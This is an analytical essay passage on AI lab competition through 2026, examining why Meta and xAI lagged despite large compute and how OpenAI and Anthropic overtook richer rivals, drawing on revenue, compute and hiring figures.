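Much of the coverage at the time was about cheating. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta admitted boosting its benchmark results with specialised, unreleased versions of the model. Critics also accused the company of training on the test questions, which a Meta executive denied. The affair damaged Meta's reputation, but it doesn't explain why the models were weak.

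Two technical problems are easier to connect to the result. The Llama 4 models answered immediately instead of reasoning first. OpenAI had released o1 seven months earlier, and DeepSeek had published its method for R1 in January 2025, but Meta didn't release a reasoning model until April 2026. Meta's training recipe was also inefficient. The company later said its rebuilt pre-training system could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

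Some of that tenfold gain is ordinary progress. Most estimates of how fast methods improve across the field range from threefold to tenfold a year, and the two recipes were a year apart. If the true rate is tenfold, Meta's old recipe was about normal for its time. If it is threefold and the new recipe is about as good as other labs', the old one wasted roughly two thirds of Meta's compute. Either way, Meta had 100,000 H100s in one place and had not used them to produce a competitive model.

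### Rebuilding with hired researchers

Mark Zuckerberg responded by paying to assemble a new research team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports pay packages of several hundred million dollars and sometimes more than $1 billion in the hiring spree that followed. Meta spent at least another $1 billion buying out Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's venture fund. By the end of June 2025 it had recruited at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI. More followed, including Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI and a co-founder of the start-up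 Thinking Machines.

The new team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's model design, optimisation and data selection while the company kept reorganising. In March 2026 Zuckerberg created a second group, Applied AI, which reported to the chief technology officer instead of Wang. Many people saw it as a hedge against the new lab failing.

Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, was Meta's first reasoning model and the first it had released without open weights. Meta described it as small and fast by design, a test of the new recipe before larger runs. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed it behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kan and colleagues were less impressed, noting that Llama 3 had been the best open model when it came out, while Muse Spark trailed two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. It was also weak at long office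 tasks, with a rating of 1,427 compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

Meta then released updates quickly. On the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in August 2026, the April model scored 43, July's version 1.1 scored 51 and version 1.2 scored 54, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. Claude Opus 5 led with 61. Meta's lag on the ECI fell from 19 months at the end of 2025 to six months that August.

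The 13-month improvement overstates Meta's progress, because Meta released no major model in the year before Muse Spark, so its lag grew daily. A fairer starting point is 30 June 2025, when the rebuilding had just begun and Meta was 12 months behind. Over the next 13 and a half months, Meta covered about 19 and a half months of frontier progress, roughly 1.4 times the leaders' pace.

### What the hiring bought

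Meta's recovery is some of the best evidence for the talent explanation. Before June 2025, the company had chips, money, data and billions of users, but it still fell behind. Within a year of hiring people who had built frontier models elsewhere, it had a competitive training recipe. We would expect this if much of the know-how is unwritten and moves with people.

But Meta changed almost everything else at the same time. Its lab's compute grew fourfold in 2025, to about a million H100-equivalents. It adopted reasoning methods that any lab could have learned from DeepSeek's paper, and in the spring of 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks. A cheaper team with the same chips and instructions might also have recovered. In August 2026, Moonshot was closer to the record than Meta, with fewer chips and no billion-dollar pay packages.

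What hired researchers know probably also goes out of date. A researcher who left OpenAI in June 2025 knew how it trained models then, but OpenAI has improved its methods since. This may be why poaching helped Meta catch up with the pack but has not put it in the lead. Keeping the new staff is another problem. One of three compute specialists Meta hired from OpenAI in April 2026 had quit by July over the culture of Meta's infrastructure group.

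### SemiAnalysis's forecast and the results since

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues argued that Meta was the only hyperscaler or new lab on course to be world class in data, talent and compute, the three things a frontier model needs. Its advertising profits could pay for the chips, and unlike Google it had no large cloud business competing for those chips. It was building five data center sites of at least a gigawatt each. They thought it very possible that Meta would be better than Google within six months. Even in their optimistic case, Meta would not match Anthropic and OpenAI until the end of 2026.

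The forecast about Google came true quickly on the Artificial Analysis index, where Google was behind Meta by early September. But Google stayed ahead on the ECI, where Gemini 4 Argon, released in late October, scored 11 points above Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta introduced a newer model on 12 October. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model, with leading results on personal and professional agent tasks. Meta trained it at Prometheus, its first gigawatt-scale site, on a larger base model than Muse Spark's. To test the effect of the larger base, Meta plotted scores on the kinds of tasks it had targeted in later training against scores on tasks it had not. At a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the other tasks than Muse Spark 1.3. This fits the compute explanation, since bigger pre-training runs seem to produce skills that carry over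 to new tasks. However, the comparison is Meta's own, and after Llama 4 its self-selected results deserve less trust than an outside test.

Meta looks unlikely to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of the year. Both of those labs scored 174 on the ECI at the end of November. Meta's release that month was Muse Ember, a small model that competes on price. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), it matches the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at about a third of the cost.

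SemiAnalysis also underestimated the competition, writing that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. Eight days later, Kimi K3 was within two points of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and six points ahead of Meta's newest model (Artificial Analysis, 2026; OODA Loop).

Kan and colleagues said they would change their minds if Meta made an irreversible long-term deal to sell compute, ended the task-writing group, or lost top researchers. Musk's company has since gone a long way towards making such a deal.

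### xAI: a fast start

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven researchers. For its second model, Grok 2, the company rented 20,000 H100 chips from the cloud company Oracle. It then built its own data centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. The first 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that trains most AI models, were running in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that another 100,000 were running by February 2025.

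xAI's models improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* ranks that model sixth of the 102 Epoch was tracking when Grok 3 came out in April 2025. Grok 4 followed in July and took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. It also came within a point of the record on the ECI. xAI had reached the top of a leading index about two years after its founding, which is hard to explain without its unusually fast purchase of chips. Its experienced founding team also contributed.

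### Departures and the coding gap

xAI lost ground in the second half of 2025. Coding was its most obvious weakness. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some of xAI's own staff were using Anthropic's Claude to write code instead of Grok.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 for $250 billion in stock. Peers questioned the price two months later in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. The last two of the eleven founding researchers left that month, according to *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack* (Banks, 2026). Managers from SpaceX and Tesla came in to evaluate the remaining staff and dismiss those who fell short.

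Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* counted more than 50 researchers and engineers, in addition to the co-founders, who had resigned or lost their jobs since the purchase. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported that Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who became xAI's president, told staff the company was "clearly behind". According to Briefly's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*, Musk directed product changes himself, ran a round-the-clock group chat and moved engineers between projects, and employees said this left other leaders with narrower roles.

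### Trouble at Colossus 1

SpaceX planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three data centre sites working as one. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report, explains why that failed. Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two sites, and its ageing network was too slow to connect them well. The site also held several generations of Nvidia chips. When a training run splits each step across many machines, all of them must finish before the next step can begin, so the newest chips sat idle until the oldest finished.

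Meta faced a similar problem of distance at Prometheus, which consists of 27 data centres on six campuses, one of them at least 75 km from the rest, and it designed a special network for the site. Kan and colleagues explain that signals within one section of the network take 1 to 10 microseconds, while the speed of light in fibre prevents a site 100 km away from responding in less than about 500. A lab can therefore pre-train a model within one region and spread reinforcement learning, which is less sensitive to delays, across distant ones. Musk's engineers could in principle have divided the work this way too. They had built Colossus 1 very quickly, but it was poorly suited to their later plan for it.

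xAI also got little out of its chips. In May 2026, Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cited a report in The Information that the company was using 11% of their potential. That could mean that most chips were idle, that busy chips ran far below their peak speed, or both. Even well-run labs get much less than peak speed from their chips. If a good lab gets a third of peak speed, 11% would mean that xAI got about a third as much work from each chip. Its 0.62 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would then have done about as much work as 0.2 million at a good lab.

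Demand for Grok was also weak. Downloads fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, so xAI did not need the spare capacity to run the chatbot.

### Renting chips to rivals

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs, to Anthropic, which didn't have enough computing power to serve its customers. Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". The value of the deal grew with each disclosure. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) gave an analyst's early estimate. *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (Bloomberg, 2026) took its figures from SpaceX's share prospectus. The Chinese news report *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (IT之家, 2026) summarised later filings by SpaceX and Anthropic.

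| Date of figure | Customer | Payment to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Anthropic | $3 billion to $4 billion a year, an analyst's estimate |
| 20 May 2026 | Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total |
| From October 2026 | Google | $920 million a month until June 2029, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | up to $120.5 billion until 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December |

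*The New York Times* reported on 23 November that Google's payments were lower, at about $800 million a month. The contract totals are also not guaranteed, because either side can leave with 90 days' notice once Anthropic's initial fixed terms end in January and March 2027.

Labs with many customers were short of compute, as Google's contract shows, while SpaceX had more than it could use well. Epoch AI estimates that the 110,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, so Google is paying around $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. That is more than four times what its own chips cost it, and Google would hardly pay that much unless it needed the capacity quickly.

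If a lack of compute had been xAI's main problem, it would be hard to explain why it rented chips to its rivals. It did so partly because Colossus 1 was unsuitable for SpaceX's training plans, and partly because SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June, wanted revenue to show investors. SpaceXAI, as xAI was now called, also kept most of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the company still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the middle of 2026, nearly as many as Anthropic had used six months earlier.

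### Cursor, Grok 4.6 and Musk's admissions

SpaceX began working with Cursor, a start-up that makes a popular coding tool, and completed a $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026. SpaceXAI worked with Cursor to train Grok 4.5, released in July, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026).

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models. This was five points above Grok 4.5, released a month earlier, and 23 above Grok 4.3. On the ECI, however, Grok 4.6 was five months behind the record.

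Banks argues that SpaceXAI, which lost its last founders in March, could not have caught up with OpenAI by August unless something other than the model was responsible, and points to what SpaceX owns. The timing suggests SpaceXAI did not depend on its founders for further progress. It kept its chips when they left, and presumably its code and many of its methods. But it had also gained Cursor's engineers and their knowledge of how programmers use AI, so the episode is a poor test of whether compute can replace talent. Some of that new talent was leaving too, and Gizmodo's *Not 'Used to Losing'* cites a count of 45 departures from Cursor since April.

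In mid-August, days after the release of Grok 4.6, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. That same week, he publicly predicted that the next version of Grok would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

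Musk's private messages were blunter than his public statements. *The New York Times* reported in November that in August he had briefly renamed a chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, quotes him telling staff that what matters is "revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". Musk may have exaggerated to make engineers work harder, but he had little to gain from inventing a weakness he publicly denied.

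By November the AI unit, renamed again, this time to SpaceXSI, was producing more than half of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX had closed a project on AI companions and moved engineers from another project to work on Grok's core abilities. It was also planning $74 billion of new data centres in Arizona and Texas. Its largest customer, Anthropic, was using SpaceX's chips to develop and serve models that competed with Grok.

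### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

SpaceX's new business resembles that of Microsoft and Amazon, which have never led the frontier with their own models but profit from other companies' models. Before 2026, Microsoft gave OpenAI only about 20% of the revenue from the OpenAI models it ran for its cloud customers. Amazon had installed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that more than half of that capacity may have gone to Anthropic.

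Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology and an early lead in coding assistants with GitHub Copilot. Kan and colleagues think it wasted both.

Apple has spent far less on data centres than the hyperscalers. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Siri assistant in 2024 and agreed in January 2026 to base its next models on Google's Gemini. All three companies are much richer than Anthropic was when it reached the frontier. They are good evidence that capital isn't enough to reach the frontier, but weaker evidence about compute, because none of them is known to have given its own model developers as much compute as the leading labs have.

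### Other explanations for the two failures

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, Meta's lab and xAI had about the same amount of compute at the end of 2024, which counts against the explanation that Meta and xAI fell behind because they bought their chips too late.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | 90% interval | Months behind, June 2025 | Months behind, December 2025 | Months behind, August 2026 |
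|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 12 | 19 | 6 |

A year later, 15 months of progress separated the first of these three labs from the last. The number of chips each had in late 2024 does not explain that gap, though differences in compute during 2025 may have contributed. Anthropic's fleet grew almost sixfold that year, Meta's fourfold and xAI's threefold.

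The companies may instead have fallen behind because they used their chips for other products. This is partly true of Meta, which said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. The table already counts only the AI lab's share, but at the bottom of the interval, Meta's lab would have had only 60% as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2024. The explanation doesn't fit xAI, which had far fewer users to serve.

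A single bad training run can't explain much of Meta's lag. Large runs fail at other labs too, but OpenAI released GPT-5 within six months of the disappointing GPT-4.5. Meta, which had missed the move to reasoning models, took a year to release its next major model. xAI declined gradually after releasing a strong model.

Weak leadership is harder to rule out as a cause. At Meta, results improved after Wang took over, but new people, more chips and a new recipe arrived with him, and Zuckerberg was in charge throughout. At xAI, Musk was in charge during both Grok 4's success and the slump that followed. He intervened more often in 2026 and more people left, but Grok's scores rose that summer. Insiders' complaints about his management may be justified and still not explain xAI's uneven results.

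Compute still explains part of why these labs fell behind, because neither ever used the most. Epoch AI ranked Meta fourth and SpaceXAI fifth in compute among five labs at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI did about as well as its chips would predict. SpaceXAI is therefore a weaker counterexample to the compute explanation than its reputation suggests, unless the 11% figure means that its chips were mostly idle. In that case, it did surprisingly well with the few it used.

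Meta remains an exception, because at the end of 2025 its best model lagged the frontier by much more than its compute did. By August 2026 the capability gap had shrunk to roughly what its compute would predict. Meta had the chips to catch up, but for most of 2025 its training recipe wasn't good enough to use them well.

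## OpenAI and Anthropic: labs that overtook richer rivals

Meta and xAI fell behind despite having plenty of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic each passed a rival with more computing power, money and users. OpenAI built GPT-3 and GPT-4 before Google had comparable models. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start it, passed OpenAI in revenue in spring 2026 and took the record for capability that June.

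### Google's head start

Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on that design a year later. Google had been using its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015. It also had two of the world's best research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, while OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations.

At first Google kept pace with OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, Google's T5 had 11 billion that October, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion the following February. Then in May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion.

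Google could easily have paid for GPT-3. The 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimates that the training compute cost $5 million and guesses at another $10 million for labour. Google was spending about $40 billion a year on research and capital projects, so GPT-3 would have cost it 0.04% of one year's budget. Google also had the chips, since GPT-3 took only about twice the compute that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017.

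### Gwern Branwen's explanation

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020), written a few months after GPT-3, argued that Google's labs had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked conviction. The hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can get increasingly intelligent behaviour just by training larger networks on more data. Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI believed this, but most of the field thought it was naive.

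By Branwen's account, Google Brain was too practical to gamble on such an idea and mostly built large models that it could put into products like Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by inventing the right algorithm for each part of the mind, one at a time, and would spend heavily on scale only after an algorithm had proved itself. It had secure funding from Google and no reason to hurry.

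OpenAI, by contrast, could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it lost little by betting everything on scale. This part of the argument, which is about incentives more than vision, may be the stronger one. A lab with a comfortable budget and several promising projects has good reasons not to put most of its resources into one unproven idea, even if some of its researchers believe in it.

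Branwen judged the labs from outside, partly by their researchers' tweets and partly by the models they had not released. This risks circularity, because a lab's failure to build a huge model is both the thing to explain and the evidence for the explanation. The evidence for OpenAI's conviction is better, because its leaders reorganised the whole company to pay for scaling before GPT-3 existed.

Google's labs took up scaling quickly once OpenAI had shown that it worked, contrary to Branwen's forecast that few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, though it didn't announce the model for another year. Google's PaLM followed in 2022 with 540 billion.

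A lab's belief in scaling gives it an edge only while rivals don't share it. Branwen had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible, because scientists who know that a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it. By 2023 every serious lab believed in scaling, so that belief can explain OpenAI's early lead but not the order of the labs since.

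### What Microsoft's money bought

OpenAI needed money for chips, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company that could take investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. It also provided the cluster of Nvidia chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

OpenAI might have been able to afford GPT-3 without Microsoft, but only barely. The final run cost about $5 million. If final runs took a tenth of its research compute, as they did in 2024, the whole effort needed about $50 million of compute. The nonprofit raised only about $130 million in donations in its history. GPT-4 would clearly have been too expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that it cost more than $100 million to train.

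Microsoft's record supports Branwen. It had the money, the data centres and a language-model team, but the team's largest model was a tenth the size of GPT-3. If money had been the scarce ingredient, Microsoft could have built GPT-3 itself. Instead, it paid OpenAI to do it, in return for a capped share of whatever OpenAI achieved. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents under which OpenAI could declare artificial general intelligence, ending Microsoft's claim on later work, only after earning $100 billion in profits.

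EleutherAI, a volunteer group, shows the limits of conviction without a rich backer. It formed in 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3. Its members believed in scaling as firmly as anyone at OpenAI, but they depended on donated chips. Their largest model, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, a ninth as many as GPT-3.

### Google's recovery

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google already had its own chatbots but had not released them to the public, partly to protect its reputation and its search business. It had already lost ground by not training the largest models, and holding back the ones it had set it back further.

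In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The two had been running separate language-model projects, PaLM at Google and Gopher at DeepMind. The merged lab put its effort into one family of models, Gemini.

The first Gemini, released in December 2023, trailed GPT-4 by about a year and a half of progress at the pace of that time. Google caught up the following May and briefly held the record twice in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro. In response to the second, it was Altman who declared a code red, and OpenAI regained the record within weeks with GPT-5.2.

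The merger changed Google's organisation and left most of its staff and chips in place, but it may not be why Google caught up with GPT-4. ChatGPT had alarmed Google's managers five months earlier, and that alone might have been enough. Meta gained 15 points on the ECI between the end of 2023 and July 2024 without merging anything, so catching up with GPT-4 evidently didn't require a reorganisation. The merger may have helped more with reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024. Google had one within months, while Meta took until April 2026.

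Google's chips help explain how fast it could move once it had decided to. Epoch AI estimates that no company held more AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google's own chips were cheap. But the chips can't explain why Google fell behind and then caught up, because it owned TPUs at both times.

### Google's place in late 2026

People disagree about whether Google has slipped again. It ranks either as a close third or in the second group, depending on the date and on how much weight an index gives to office work and software agents.

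Compute alone does not explain which labs lead. At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had about as much compute as OpenAI and more than Anthropic, yet it has seldom held the record. SemiAnalysis blames Google's cloud business, which competes with DeepMind for chips. Anthropic's contracts show how large that competing demand is. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. That is more than it owes Amazon ($110.0 billion) or Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it makes money when that rival beats its own lab, which may weaken the pressure to give Gemini every available chip.

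### Anthropic's founders and suppliers

Anthropic started with a belief in scaling that Google had lacked. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his co-founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on scaling laws. They knew from experience how to plan and carry out a very large training run. Even so, they needed three years and several hundred million dollars' worth of compute to match GPT-4.

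The compute came from cloud companies. Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic in 2023. Amazon had put in $8 billion by April 2026, when it promised up to $25 billion more, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Amazon was probably more willing to finance a challenger because Microsoft could offer OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, while Amazon had nothing comparable of its own.

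These partners got little control for their money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a special share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

Anthropic also learned to use whatever chips it could get. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that assigns each job to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. Anthropic says the software took years to build. It lets the company buy from almost any supplier with spare capacity, while OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips.

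### Concentrating on code

OpenAI had by far the larger business when Anthropic began selling models, and ChatGPT went on to reach roughly a billion users. Through 2025 OpenAI also built image and video generators. Anthropic built neither and concentrated on business customers, above all programmers, and it spent heavily on coding tasks for training.

That choice affected how many chips Anthropic could keep for research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of this went on serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion against revenue of $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. In 2025 OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on serving users against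 revenue of $13 billion, or more than 60 cents per dollar.

The comparison is rough because the years differ and the two companies may classify free users differently. But a gap that large must have some real cause, most likely their different customers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, while most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

Its models' skill at coding may also help Anthropic's own researchers, who write code too. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails.

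### When the revenue lines crossed

Both companies report annualised revenue, which is recent sales multiplied up to a full year.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| February 2026 | about $19 billion | $25 billion |
| Early April 2026 | above $30 billion | not reported |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | not reported |
| July to August 2026 | $65 billion | above $40 billion |
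| October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion |

The February and April figures for Anthropic come from The Information, the May figure from Fortune (2026) and the October figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Hardly anyone expected Anthropic's revenue to pass OpenAI's so early. Epoch AI had projected that this would happen in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a range from February 2026 to April 2027. The projection extended growth trends of tenfold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI. Investors had heard that Anthropic planned for growth of fourfold or less during 2026, but it grew ninefold in ten months.

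The date when Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's depends on the accounting, since only Anthropic includes the cloud companies' share of its sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that OpenAI's $50 billion would be $70 billion if it counted Anthropic's way. Anthropic was at about $73 billion in mid-September, when the $70 billion figure was circulating, so on that basis the two were almost level. If the same adjustment applied in the spring, OpenAI's February figure would be $35 billion, and Anthropic would have passed it in May instead of April.

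Anthropic leads OpenAI in revenue even when both count it OpenAI's way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who said the change would cut Anthropic's figure by only 6–10%. OpenAI has claimed the cut would be about a quarter. The first estimate puts Anthropic at $66–69 billion in September and the second at $55 billion, compared with OpenAI's $50 billion. OpenAI's method is more useful here because a lab can buy chips only with money it keeps.

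Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's before its models did. It took the ECI record only in June. A lab can evidently win the most valuable customers with a model that is best at their work, even if it is only good at everything else. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have helped Anthropic, since OpenAI couldn't offer its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds until about that time.

### The compute shortage

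Amodei had been proud of spending less. He told Fortune in December 2025, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". That month he also complained at a conference that some rivals were taking reckless risks, and most listeners took him to mean OpenAI.

By April 2026 Anthropic was short of chips because it had planned for fourfold growth and got ninefold growth. It stopped letting subscribers use their normal Claude allowance in outside tools such as the AI agent OpenClaw, and made them buy extra capacity instead. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes slower service and tighter limits on Claude Opus 4.6, which sent programmers back to OpenAI and its new GPT-5.5.

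In a memo that month headed "Compute is the ballgame", OpenAI told investors that it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from the 1.9 it had in 2025, and planned to have 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. OpenAI argued that a lab without enough chips has to ration its product, and that a lab with plenty can also serve hundreds of millions of people who pay little or nothing. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, which published the memo's contents, sided with OpenAI.

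These were a company's estimates of its rival, written for people it wanted money from, but part of the case has held up. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute that cost significantly more than its long-term supply. SpaceX was probably the main seller. Anthropic's total compute bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. At the old ratio, the bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower, which is a fair guess at the most the shortage cost Anthropic that quarter. The higher bill contributed to an operating loss of $567 million.

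Anthropic's growth slowed as well. It added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz blames the models more, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Both explanations probably apply, and the quarterly totals can't separate them. By autumn OpenAI was growing faster. It grew by as much as 25% in the six weeks to early October, while Anthropic took three months to grow that much.

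The memo's larger claim, that OpenAI's extra supply would decide the contest, has held up less well. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $81 billion in the seven months after the memo, and at the end of November the two labs' best models had the same ECI score. A lab that is short of chips can buy more within months if it has the money and a supplier has capacity to sell.

Anthropic has nevertheless adopted OpenAI's view of compute. By November it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion was due within a year, which is most of what it currently earns in a year. It can't get out of most of these contracts, although about $214 billion of an earlier total was conditional or cancellable. Most of its customers, however, can leave at short notice. It still owns very little. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million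 of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in half a year with its $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

### Conviction as cause, compute as condition

The table sets out who was ahead on each of the six factors before each challenger overtook its rival.

| Factor | OpenAI and Google, 2020 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 |
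|---|---|---|
| Compute | Google far ahead | OpenAI ahead by about half |
| Capital | Google far ahead | OpenAI ahead |
| Talent | Google had many more researchers | similar know-how, larger staff at OpenAI |
| Data | about equal, mostly public text | similar public text, more emphasis on code at Anthropic |
| Research culture | OpenAI alone bet on scale | both bet on scale, Anthropic on fewer products |
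| Distribution | Google far ahead | OpenAI far ahead with consumers |

Research culture best explains why OpenAI overtook Google, which had more of everything else. Talent also played a part, since Sutskever had worked at Google Brain before he co-founded OpenAI. OpenAI led because of its conviction, but it also needed compute, which Google already had and OpenAI had to find a backer to provide. EleutherAI shared that conviction but never got enough compute.

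Belief in scale and the money to pursue it don't guarantee success. Inflection AI, which a co-founder of DeepMind started in 2022, had both. It raised $1.3 billion in one round and ordered 22,000 H100s. It had a capable model but few paying customers when Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024.

The same formula doesn't explain how Anthropic overtook OpenAI, because both labs had the same conviction, formed in part by the same people. Know-how from OpenAI explains how Anthropic, a start-up, reached the frontier, but not how it passed OpenAI, which had that know-how too. The best remaining explanation is Anthropic's decision to concentrate on code and on businesses that pay by use, which produced more revenue from each chip and left more chips for research. Compute also mattered directly, since Anthropic lost customers and money by running short of it in the year it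 overtook OpenAI.

The condition has also become much harder to meet. GPT-3's final training run cost about $5 million, which a few donors could have covered. Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. A new lab with an idea that the leaders reject would probably need a backer willing to commit billions before anyone knew whether the idea worked.

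## Hiring, departures and researchers' own accounts

Since 2024 investors have committed billions to several new labs that had no model to show, choosing them mostly for their founders' reputations. Well-known researchers founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines and Reflection, which then got money and chips. These labs are a cleaner test of the talent explanation than Meta's hiring spree, because Meta added many chips along with the new staff. Research culture is harder to test, because most of the evidence is researchers' accounts of places where they have worked.

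### Start-ups built on famous researchers

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and started SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build only a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing before it. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) reports that SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, though it had no product, revenue or published research. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion by late August 2026, when an investor's hints had set off rumours of a first model. In October, FutureSearch found that SSI had still released no model, paper or product.

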